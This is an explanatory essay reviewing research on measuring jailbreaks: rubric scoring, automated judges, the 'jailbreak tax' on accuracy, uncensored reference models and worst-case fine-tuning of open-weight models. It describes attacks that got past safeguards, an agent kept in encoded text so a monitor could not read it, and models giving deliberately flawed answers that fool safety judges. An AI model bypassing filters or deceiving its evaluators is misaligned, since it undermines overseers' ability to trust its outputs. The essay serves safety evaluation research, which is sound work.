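| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| A check on the model's internal activations, then a stronger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

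The last system is the one Anthropic prepared for everyday use. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and none found a jailbreak that reached half detail on all eight questions. Four jailbreaks had reached that level against the first system in the table, and one had against the second.

The counts are small, so the apparent steady improvement may partly reflect chance. At the first system's rate, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions and showing participants the old questions with their rubrics. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the unsafeguarded model's detail, which gave participants a reason to go beyond half.

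Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who tests the system. Nobody in the contest found one that made the third system answer in as much detail as an unsafeguarded model. Expert testers outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

### Detail is not accuracy

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from information that someone could act on, and that scores may have been too high in some cases and too low in others. They also note that they tested only a chatbot with preset questions, and that their participants represent only some of the people who might attack such a system. The method does not check whether the helpful-only answers are correct.

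*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* tested this kind of rubric in chemistry. When the researchers planted realistic mistakes in good answers, such as a wrong temperature or steps in the wrong order, the rubric caught 10.5% of them. Under a similar rubric, a sourdough recipe could get full marks even if it listed baking before the first rise. Chemical weapons experts also compared 120 pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that was more likely to work. The rubric's choice matched theirs 75% of the time, but choosing the longer answer matched 72% of the time.

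The most revealing test scored published, expert-checked procedures for making harmless chemicals against rubrics that the researchers had built from language models' answers to the same tasks. Answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82% of the rubrics' key terms, while the published procedures contained about 40%, roughly the same as answers from the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers were arguing for a rival scoring method and so had a motive to find faults, but that does not easily explain this result. A rubric made from a model's answers measures resemblance to those answers, so a correct answer that uses a different method loses points.

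Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for the research organisation FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares several companies' models. They built each rubric from up to ten answers by a jailbroken open-weight model, after discarding those that did not comply well enough. They sorted the topics into harmful and harmless ones and counted only the harmful ones. An answer also had to score at least 0.75 out of 1 for both compliance with the request and relevance to it, which reduces how much an answer can gain from harmless rewording.

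Their threshold of half also differs from Anthropic's, because it is half of the rubric's harmful content, whatever the reference model's average. If all 12 points in the bread example counted, the candidate with 5 would fail their test, although it passes Anthropic's.

Timm and colleagues checked their scoring against human labels for 600 attempts and found 89% agreement. Because of stricter scoring rules, the automated judges wrongly counted only 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as jailbreaks, but they missed 23.6% of the real ones, and 33% in biology. The human labelers were experienced in attacking models but were not subject experts, so they could tell whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct.

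## Can judges recognise detailed and realistic harmful answers?

Rubric scores and attack success rates are reliable only if the judge that produces them is accurate. Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, and they need many harmful answers to do this well. If 95 of 100 test answers are refusals and the other five are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless would be right 95% of the time without recognising a single harmful answer. Uncensored models can supply the harmful answers these tests need.

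### Dolphin and the StrongREJECT study

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* while building StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own judge. They planned to test judges on answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 70B under 17 jailbreaks. Few of the jailbreaks worked, so they added a Dolphin model, a version of Mixtral 8×7B fine-tuned to remove its safety training, which often gave high-quality harmful answers.

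Five hired labellers graded answers to 60 of the requests. A grade of 1 meant the answer was useless to someone with the harmful goal, and 5 meant it gave as much help as a competent model could. The labellers worked until the $2,500 budget ran out, by which point they had labelled 1,361 answers. The researchers took the median of the five grades for each answer and rescaled it to a range of 0 to 1.

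The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that decides whether an answer refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A bread recipe rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness would score (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875. A refusal scores zero regardless of its other ratings, and the judge must treat an irrelevant answer as a refusal.

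The researchers compared this judge with earlier ones. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the labellers', and the errors are average distances between the judge's scores and the labellers'.

| Judge | Bias | Error, all answers | Error, answers people rated above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for refusals | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 Judge, a harm scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
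| PAIR's judge, a scale of rule violations | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained version | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The last column shows why the harmful answers were needed. The moderation filter has a smaller overall error than GPT-4 Judge, but it misses almost all the harmful answers. The published averages imply that people rated only about a quarter of the answers above zero, even with Dolphin included, so a judge that marked everything harmless would have had about the same overall error as the filter. StrongREJECT does far better, though its error on answers with some harm is still about four-fifths of a step on the five-point scale.

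If most of the harmful answers came from Dolphin, a judge could do well partly by recognising Dolphin's writing style. Ranking the jailbreaks using only GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers avoids this problem. On those answers, the prompted StrongREJECT judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the labellers' ranking. The keyword search had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to favour the jailbreaks that the labellers ranked lower.

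### Detail, realism, actionability and accuracy

A harmful answer can be good in several ways, and most scores combine them. Detail is the amount of specific, relevant information in an answer. Realism is how easily a text would pass as genuine. For example, a made-up bakery newsletter is realistic if customers would believe it came from the bakery. An answer is actionable if someone could follow it without working out missing steps. It is accurate if what it says is true and, for instructions, if the method would work.

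An answer can be detailed and realistic without being accurate. A sourdough recipe that gives every weight to the gram but allows only ten minutes for the first rise is detailed, reads like a cookbook and is easy to follow, but it will produce a dense loaf. "Let the dough double in size, then bake until brown" is accurate enough but too vague for a beginner. Realism and accuracy are even less connected in deception, where a fake news story is meant to be false and so has to be realistic but hardly needs to be accurate.

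StrongREJECT's "specific" rating measures detail. Its "convincing" rating is the closest to realism, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of accuracy, which it is not. The judge has no reference answer, cannot look anything up, and is instructed to choose the higher rating when in doubt. It must note any errors it sees, so it may catch some, but it will miss fluent errors that the judging model would also make. The researchers chose these two ratings from ten candidates because they best predicted the researchers' own scores on 15 requests, which is a reasonable way to build a predictor but doesn't ensure that answers rated convincing are accurate.

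Souly and colleagues told the human labellers, by contrast, to check facts with a web search and to deduct points for subtle errors. This was feasible because a person with internet access could answer the requests well within an hour. Checking would be much harder for a question that only a specialist could answer.

The labellers also had to look for subtle ways in which a text was unrealistic and consider whether someone could use it without editing. The requests included disinformation and social engineering, where realism matters most. But each labeller gave only one overall grade, so the grades don't show how realistic Dolphin's writing was apart from its detail or accuracy. A judge's "convincing" rating is only a prediction of what readers would think. A direct test would be to mix genuine newsletters with a model's imitations and ask readers to pick out the fakes.

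The judge instructions in *Style Over Substance* (2026) define an unsafe answer as one with operationally useful content, such as concrete steps, methods or code. Actionability is the right criterion, but using it does not guarantee consistent verdicts. The paper reports that changing how a reply is presented, without changing its content, can flip a judge's verdict.

### Judging the answers that jailbreaks produce

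An uncensored model usually answers a plain question directly, whereas jailbroken answers may be embedded in stories, hedged or half incoherent, which makes them harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test four judges on answers from four open-weight models. Most of the answers were produced by jailbreaks, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier had shown almost no bias in the StrongREJECT study, but here it was right on only 45% of the answers Llama-3.1-8B gave without a jailbreak. Combining the judges' verdicts by vote would not have solved the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

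The researchers collected human labels only for answers that the small StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, then balanced the harmful and harmless ones. This removed the easy refusals and meant that random guessing would be right half the time, so these figures do not mean that judges get half of all answers wrong. They do mean that a second judge adds little to the first one's verdict on flagged answers, which are the answers counted in an attack success rate.

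The labels in that study also have little to do with accuracy. People graded whether the model was trying to comply, so computer code that would not run could still count as harmful. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, left out factual errors because checking them requires outside knowledge. They had 17 pairs of students rank answers from three small models to about 1,000 prompts, then gave the same task to three large models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the large models scored 0.53 to 0.60 with the students and 0.70 to 0.79 with one another, so judges can evidently agree on rankings of harm that differ from people's.

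Judges also err in different directions. The large models in that study labelled fewer answers harmful than the students did. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), by contrast, a human audit found that the judge labelled many refusals as compliance and few compliant answers as refusals. In a pilot, a separate check flagged six answers as invalid, but none of them were answers that a person had labelled incoherent. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges differed by about 30% on the success rate of the same attacks against two models. An evaluator who changes judges halfway through a project could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

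### Counting words in common

Giving a judge a good answer for comparison can help it. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 judges and simpler measures, some of which use such a reference answer. It counted an answer as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant and useful. For each request, it collected four harmful answers and eight harmless ones: three safe replies, three answers to unrelated requests, a repetition of the request, and a reply that agreed to help and then stopped.

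Uncensored models, such as an abliterated Llama, wrote two of the four harmful answers, and jailbroken models wrote the other two. People reviewed all four. An older uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, wrote the reference answers, except for requests from one existing dataset, where the researchers reused answers that people had already labelled.

A measure earned half credit on a request if it rated all four harmful answers above all the safe ones. It earned full credit if it also rated them above the irrelevant and useless ones, and three-quarters for a tie. The best existing measure, at 0.823, was ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer under test. The best existing prompted judge, GPT-4o with the StrongREJECT instructions, scored 0.750, and the HarmBench classifier scored 0.436.

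Counting words surprisingly beats a language model overall, apparently because it does much better on replies that agreed to help and then stopped. On these, word overlap scored 0.976 and the StrongREJECT judge 0.632. The JailbreakBench judge gave these empty replies an average of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions said to treat them as safe. StrongREJECT did better on the answers to unrelated requests, which are full-length texts, scoring 0.864 against 0.750 for word overlap.

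Part of word overlap's lead may therefore come from distinguishing long answers from short ones, since a longer answer is more likely to contain any given word. The main comparison doesn't include a plain word count, which would show whether this is the case. Overlap with an uncensored model's answer might also favour the two test answers that came from uncensored models. The scoring limits this advantage because the two jailbroken answers must also rank above the harmless ones.

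None of the eight harmless answers was detailed and relevant but wrong, so the benchmark can't show whether any judge would detect the ten-minute rise in the sourdough recipe. How the judges rank also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues trained their own classifier, partly on word-overlap scores, and it scored 0.896 on their benchmark, about twice the HarmBench classifier's score. But the two classifiers matched a separate set of human labels 82.9% and 82.5% of the time.

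### Guidelines written by people

In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) themselves listed what a successful answer to each of 200 harmful questions would have to name and which steps it would have to explain, averaging 4.3 points per question. They based the lists on what an attacker would need, and sometimes drew ideas from GPT-4o or from a harmless version of the question. Six experts in language-model safety then reviewed the lists. The researchers do not mention using an uncensored model in this process.

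A judge checks which points an answer contains, and the score is the share of points it finds. Across ten jailbreaks and five models, the best jailbreak averaged about 30%, although success rates above 90% had been reported for some of them on earlier benchmarks. Part of the drop comes from answers that were incomplete or based on a misunderstanding of the question. StrongREJECT wrongly counted 39% of the answers based on a misunderstanding as successes, compared with 7% for the new scoring method.

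But the 90% and the 30% measure different things. If every jailbroken bread recipe contained three of ten required points, an ordinary count could give 100% success and this one would give 30%, and both would be correct. The researchers also scored only the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of each answer, so anything useful after that didn't count. The best method's average comes from two small Llama models, the only ones they could run it on. Nobody scored uncensored versions of these models on the same points, and an uncensored Llama-2 7B might have covered only half of them.

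The guidelines make judging more consistent. When three different language models scored the same answers, the variance between their scores was 0.008, compared with 0.043 under StrongREJECT. Two human experts checked 700 items and agreed with each other 93% of the time. The main judge agreed with one expert 97% of the time and with the other 95%. This is good evidence that the judge can find the listed points. The choice of points and the accuracy of the details given under them depend on the people who wrote and reviewed the list.

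Guidelines for a single request can also specify what should not count as harmful. The rubrics in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) list exemptions, such as quoting a hateful lyric to criticise it. A model's list of key phrases would not normally make that distinction.

### A reference from a safeguarded model

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts inaccurate answers in a separate category. Its judge sorts answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers with too little detail to use, incorrect answers that are false or would not work, and successes. The judge compares each answer with a reference that covers the necessary steps and technical details.

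The researchers obtained the references indirectly from GPT-3.5-turbo, an ordinary safeguarded model, because a model asked directly would probably refuse. An uncensored model would have avoided this problem, but it might have been weaker or made different mistakes.

They tested five jailbreaks on four models with 200 requests, and five graduate students labelled the answers. These are the average success rates over the 20 combinations of model and jailbreak, calculated from their published figures:

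| Who or what decided | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.1% |
| Judge with the reference | 9.7% |
| Same judge without the reference | 18.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| Keyword search | 70.0% |

Giving the judge a reference almost halved the number of successes it reported and brought its success rate much closer to the rate from human judges. The published comparison gives only overall rates, which can be similar even when the judge and humans disagree about individual answers.

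The judge put few of the failed answers in the "incorrect" category. Liu and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the model's own limitations rather than to the jailbreak. The answers may have contained few mistakes, or the judge may have missed them. If GPT-3.5-turbo's reference answer wrongly stated that sourdough rises in ten minutes, the judge might approve a recipe with the same mistake and reject a good one. The students presumably specialised in AI safety rather than the subjects of the requests, so their labels may not expose such an error either.

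### An uncensored model's answer or an expert's list?

The methods differ in where their standard comes from and in which qualities they can detect. "Partly" means that a method picks up some evidence of a quality without testing for it directly.

| Method | Source of the standard | Detail | Realism | Actionability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | The judge's own opinion | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only errors the judge notices |
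| Word overlap in *HarmMetric Eval* | Mainly an uncensored model | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's rubrics | A helpful-only model | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| *GuidedBench* | Researchers, with expert review | Key points only | No | Yes | Partly |
| Anchored references | A safeguarded model | Yes | No | Yes | As far as the reference is right |

An uncensored model can write a reference for any question in seconds, including questions for which the evaluator has no expert to ask. If it is a version of the model under test, its answers also show roughly how much information that model can give. But its mistakes and its choice of method become part of the standard. If the references come from an older model, such as Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored from 2023, a much better answer from a current model might share fewer words with them than a mediocre one would.

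An expert can list what a harmful answer needs, leaving out impressive but useless detail and including the one step that beginners get wrong, and then apply the same list to every model. This takes time and expertise in the right subject. Six specialists in language-model safety can tell whether a guideline is clear and whether a judge can apply it, but for a question about chemistry the evaluator also needs a chemist. A detailed list is also risky to publish, so Huang and colleagues restrict access to theirs.

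The expert's list is therefore the better standard for accuracy, and an uncensored model's answer should not replace it. But the list alone does not show how much of a low score is due to the safeguards. Suppose an expert lists ten points for a good loaf and a jailbroken model covers three. If an uncensored version of the same model covers four, the jailbreak has recovered most of what the model can produce, but if the uncensored version covers nine, most of it is still missing. An evaluator who has the resources for both should have the expert write the list and then score the two models' answers against it.

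## Do jailbroken answers match what the model could say freely?

A jailbroken answer may fall short of an uncensored model's answer because the model is still partly refusing, or because the jailbreak has made it worse at the task. As in the earlier bread example, researchers can separate these causes by giving the same jailbreak to the uncensored model. That model answers willingly with or without the jailbreak, so any drop in its score means the jailbreak has made it worse at the task.

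"Lost ability" here may mean that the jailbreak confuses the model, or that it changes the question so much that a good answer to the new version is a poor answer to the original. Most of the contest prompts that Anthropic later ran on its helpful-only model seem to have failed in the second way. The reasoning also requires a model that answers everything, since one that refuses occasionally might refuse more often when a prompt looks like an attack.

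### Thirty-seven jailbreaks on Dolphin

Souly and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2024 on Dolphin, the uncensored model that also supplied harmful answers for their study of judges. They gave it 313 harmful requests under each of 37 jailbreaks and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT judge. They also measured how often each jailbreak avoided a refusal from three safeguarded models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. The jailbreaks that best avoided refusals tended to get lower-scoring answers from Dolphin.

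In a companion test, the researchers applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and gave them to GPT-4o, a safeguarded model. They reasoned that GPT-4o would willingly answer them, so a lower score would have to come from lost ability. Scores again tended to be lower under the jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals. This test isolates ability less cleanly, because a model may refuse a prompt that looks like an attack even if the question inside it is harmless.

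The trade-off between willingness and ability may also come partly from how the researchers measured willingness. They used a keyword search, which counts gibberish as compliance. A jailbreak that reduced every model to gibberish would therefore score high on willingness and low on ability. The experiments are good evidence that many jailbreaks damage answers, but weaker evidence that the jailbreaks best at avoiding refusals do the most damage.

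Even in 2024, an attacker could avoid much of this loss by trying several jailbreaks. Only six of the 37 jailbreaks averaged more than 0.3 out of 1 on GPT-4o's answers to the harmful requests, but choosing the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request gave an average of 0.95. Selecting the highest of so many scores also selects some of the judge's mistakes.

### Making a model refuse mathematics

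The Dolphin experiment still relied on a language model to evaluate harmful text. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this in their study of the jailbreak tax by using harmless questions with known answers. They took models that freely answered mathematics and biology questions, measured their accuracy, and then made them refuse questions on those subjects. The unaltered models served as the uncensored baseline.

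The researchers created the refusals in three ways. The first two were a standing instruction not to answer and further training on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights they could not change, they had GPT-4o rewrite school mathematics problems around alarming subjects while keeping the numbers the same. Claude's safety training then led it to refuse 92.8% of the rewritten problems. Because the strange wording might have made the problems harder, the researchers also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that Claude solved in this harmless form.

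The loss under a jailbreak is a share of the baseline accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ baseline accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak includes only the questions the model answered. For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. If a jailbreak gets it to answer 600 of 1,000 problems and 450 of the answers are right, its accuracy is 75%, and the jailbreak tax is (93.9 − 75) ÷ 93.9, or about 20%. The 400 unanswered problems lower the jailbreak's success rate to 60% but do not affect the tax.

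Scoring only the questions the model answers separates willingness from ability, but it can make an unreliable jailbreak look better than it is. If the model answers only the easier questions, its accuracy will be higher than on the full set, while the baseline still covers every question. The tax also depends on the type of question. On four-option biology questions, where Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 79.2%, a model that had lost all its knowledge could still get 25% by guessing, so its tax would be only 68%. A total loss in mathematics would give a tax of nearly 100%.

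### Which jailbreaks cost the most

The researchers tested eight attacks: a counter-instruction, fine-tuning, many-shot jailbreaking, GCG, AutoDAN, MultiJail, PAIR and TAP. The largest losses were on school mathematics. PAIR's tax was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B with the standing instruction, so only about 8 of every 100 answers were right.

The counter-instruction had no effect on accuracy in either subject, and fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking preserved most of it. The counter-instruction and fine-tuning are controls, because they directly undo the refusals that the researchers had added. Many-shot jailbreaking preserved ability without undoing them, so its result is more informative, although it succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one of the tests.

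A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. GCG and TAP had similar success rates on school mathematics but reduced accuracy by very different amounts, as did fine-tuning and PAIR on biology. Nikolić and colleagues counted a success only when the model gave an answer in the required format, which excludes most gibberish. They found no general trade-off between success rate and accuracy, which fits the suspicion about the keyword search in the Dolphin study. The closest they found to a trade-off was with Llama 3.1 405B on biology, where the most successful jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy slightly more.

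Most attacks reduced accuracy about as much in the 405-billion-parameter model as in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Harder problems did not consistently increase the loss. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR still removed more than 80% of the 70B model's accuracy, and MultiJail and TAP removed more than 40%, but PAIR and TAP caused their largest losses on grade-school problems.

PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the rewritten problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The wrong answers could look plausible. In the harmless version of one problem about two workers' pay, a model correctly found a difference of 20 kilograms of cargo. When jailbroken, it showed detailed working for the alarming version but answered 7.

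Some of these losses may come from changes to the question, since an attack that rewords a problem can easily leave out a number. The researchers instructed TAP to keep the core information unchanged, but it still caused some of the largest losses. Either TAP did not always follow that instruction or the new context disrupted the model's reasoning.

### Newer models often lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic returned to this question with newer models and attacks. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's working safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would, and they did the same for the baseline.

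Across the five tests, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
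| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

The cloning test accounts for nearly two-thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss. Its scores move in steps of about three percentage points, so it probably has only about 33 questions. That makes both the loss on this test and the overall average uncertain.

The cloning results also show that an attacker can still get accurate answers when the tax is high. Without maximum thinking, the jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.8% to 62.7%, a tax of 17%. With maximum thinking, the tax rose to 25%, but jailbroken accuracy also rose, to 73.2%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests.

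The improvement with stronger models may not contradict the earlier result for Llama, because the two studies overlap little in the strength of their models or in the attacks they used. The largest Llama scored about the same on biosecurity questions as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the new study. In that study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the text, and stronger models were better at decoding it. The new study did not include PAIR and TAP, which greatly reduced performance in mathematics. Stronger models may therefore cope much better with encoded questions but still answer badly when an attack changes the question itself.

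The two studies also define the loss differently. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all the questions in a test, so unanswered questions counted as wrong. Their figures therefore combine lost accuracy with any failures to answer, which the jailbreak tax is designed to separate.

Jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more on tests that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, which mainly test recall. The researchers call this pattern suggestive because they used only five tests. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more.

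One attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on harmless questions by just 2% with maximum thinking. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's filters 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. That figure counts any exchange the filter did not block, which could include a refusal or a useless answer. The study did not measure how good the harmful answers were.

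### When the jailbroken model has to do the work itself

In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6. The model worked as an agent, searching the web and delegating parts of the work to copies of itself. As in the Dolphin experiment, trained refusals could hardly explain a drop in the model's score.

The model averaged 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40.0% of that score under nine jailbreaks, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. By comparison, Opus 4.6 lost 8 to 15% on the multiple-choice tests. Even Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered the score much more here, though the researchers think it interfered with the task instructions and that an attacker could adapt it.

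The researchers had to adapt all the jailbreaks for agents, and some of the loss of ability may come from how they did so. A skilled attacker might lose less. In the encoded conditions, the agent was supposed to stay in code throughout so that a monitor couldn't read what it was doing, but it did so in only 76.5% of its turns under the best code and 27.5% under the worst. The measured loss might be larger in a test that kept the agent fully in code.

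Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, should not rely on jailbreaks to weaken the model. Their evidence supports this well for short questions. For long tasks, the loss of capability could be an obstacle, but it varied so much between jailbreaks that a developer could not rely on it without testing.

### A government test of GLM-5.2

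Tests on actual harmful requests usually measure something other than accuracy. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes 30 plainly malicious cybersecurity requests and a separate set of sensitive biology questions. For the cybersecurity requests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective.

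Language models graded whether each answer fully complied. CAISI also wrote a rubric for each question and measured the share of the rubric's relevant keywords that appeared in the answer. GLM-5.2 refused most cybersecurity requests with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. In biology, it answered more often and in more detail than the American models, and jailbreaks again often reduced the detail.

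These results show that a jailbreak can leave an attacker with less than a plain request would have produced, but not why. The jailbreak may have made GLM-5.2 treat the request as more suspicious and withhold what it would otherwise have said, or it may have impaired the model. CAISI tested only models with their trained refusals in place. If an abliterated GLM-5.2, with those refusals removed, lost just as much detail under the same jailbreaks, impairment would be the better explanation.

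CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, to match how people would run each one. That is sensible for comparing products, but part of the difference in detail may come from the filters.

Nor do the scores show whether the answers were right, since CAISI describes its biology test as measuring "compliance and detail, not accuracy".

### How far the mathematics carries over

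The results for PAIR are the clearest reason to be cautious about applying the mathematics results to harmful requests. PAIR was among the most effective attacks in the 2024 study by Souly and colleagues, which scored harmful answers on how specific and convincing they were, yet it removed nearly all of Llama's accuracy on school problems. Different models and scoring may explain some of this. But a mathematics problem has one right answer, which is lost if a number changes, while a request for a persuasive fake newsletter has many good answers and can be heavily reworded and still get one. A mathematics test therefore probably exaggerates how much the attack degrades answers to such requests.

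Many harmful requests ask for a procedure, though, and one wrong step can spoil a procedure just as it can spoil a calculation. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their system splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, and checks whether their order is possible. A language model then scores how well someone could follow the result, and a score above 0.25 out of 1 counts as a success.

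They applied it to multi-step answers that four existing collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 answers in one collection, 17 of 49 in another and 15 of 68 in a third, but none of the 77 in the fourth. The researchers found that most of the rejected answers contained false claims or faulty procedures. They did not independently determine which judgement was correct when their system disagreed with the original labels, so the rejection rates are not confirmed error rates.

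The ordering check catches a mistake that many judges miss. The test used 137 harmless how-to guides, with the steps rearranged so that at least one came too early, such as baking a loaf before the dough has risen. Of the guides each had accepted in their original order, the StrongREJECT judge changed its verdict on 1.5% and the new system on 61.0%. But the new system can accept instructions that are too vague to use, such as "tighten until secure", so a separate measure of detail is still needed.

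Wu and colleagues measured whether harmful answers were correct, but they did not score an uncensored version of the model for comparison. Their results therefore cannot separate errors caused by the jailbreak from the model's ordinary mistakes. If a jailbroken model gets three of ten steps wrong, an uncensored version might get the same three wrong when asked plainly.

A model may also get harmful answers wrong on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle, deliberate flaws. These answers fooled every judge the researchers tested that looked only at the text. More capable models were better at writing such answers, but the researchers could not predict which models would write them. Signals inside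 the models reliably revealed the deception.

When Wu and colleagues tried their fact-checking system on 154 of these answers, it still accepted 42.2% of them. With a different language model as the judge, it accepted 18.2%. The researchers had not checked each answer for errors, so some may have been accurate even though they were meant to deceive.

Deliberate errors of this kind would be hard to find with harmless questions. A model that willingly answers a biology exam has no obvious reason to falsify its answers, even under a jailbreak, but it might do so when asked about a weapon. The resulting drop in accuracy would look like damaged ability, even though it was partly caused by unwillingness. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed their results would transfer from harmless biology questions to harmful ones.

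Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to models without refusal training, and that researchers test these models on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as some in cybersecurity. Researchers can run an exploit on a test machine to see whether it works, instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

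## Does an uncensored version show the worst a model could do?

An uncensored version shows what a model will do for anyone who asks, but a determined attacker may be able to do more with the same weights. The attacker can train the model further in one field, connect it to software tools, or have a specialist direct it and correct its mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers test open-weight models after this kind of tampering as well as in their released form.

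Removing refusals is still the usual first step. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological risk because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above 20%, the mark OpenAI treats as roughly expert level.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could do a lot of extra training on a finished model but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

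The researchers trained one version only to stop refusing. They used extra reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its accuracy on graduate-level science questions. They gave other versions further training to be as capable as possible in one of the two fields, along with tools such as a web browser.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
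|---|---|---|
| **Removing refusals** | Mattered mainly on the one test that the released model refused | Nothing to gain, since the released model never refused the tests |
| **Further training and tools** | Substantial gains, with the browser contributing much of them | Slight gain on the hardest puzzles, within the margin of error |
| **Compared with OpenAI's o3** | One point ahead on one internal test, behind on the others | Level or behind |
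| **Compared with other open-weight models** | Generally ahead, often by little | Not compared |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. An assessor who tested only a version without refusals or a browser would have missed some of the improvement an attacker could easily get by adding one. Even the fully trained version did not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

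For cybersecurity, the researchers tested the models on security puzzles and in five simulated computer networks. No model succeeded in any of the networks without hints. Most failures came from the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Removing refusals could not fix these problems, and cybersecurity training did little to fix them.

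### How much the comparisons prove

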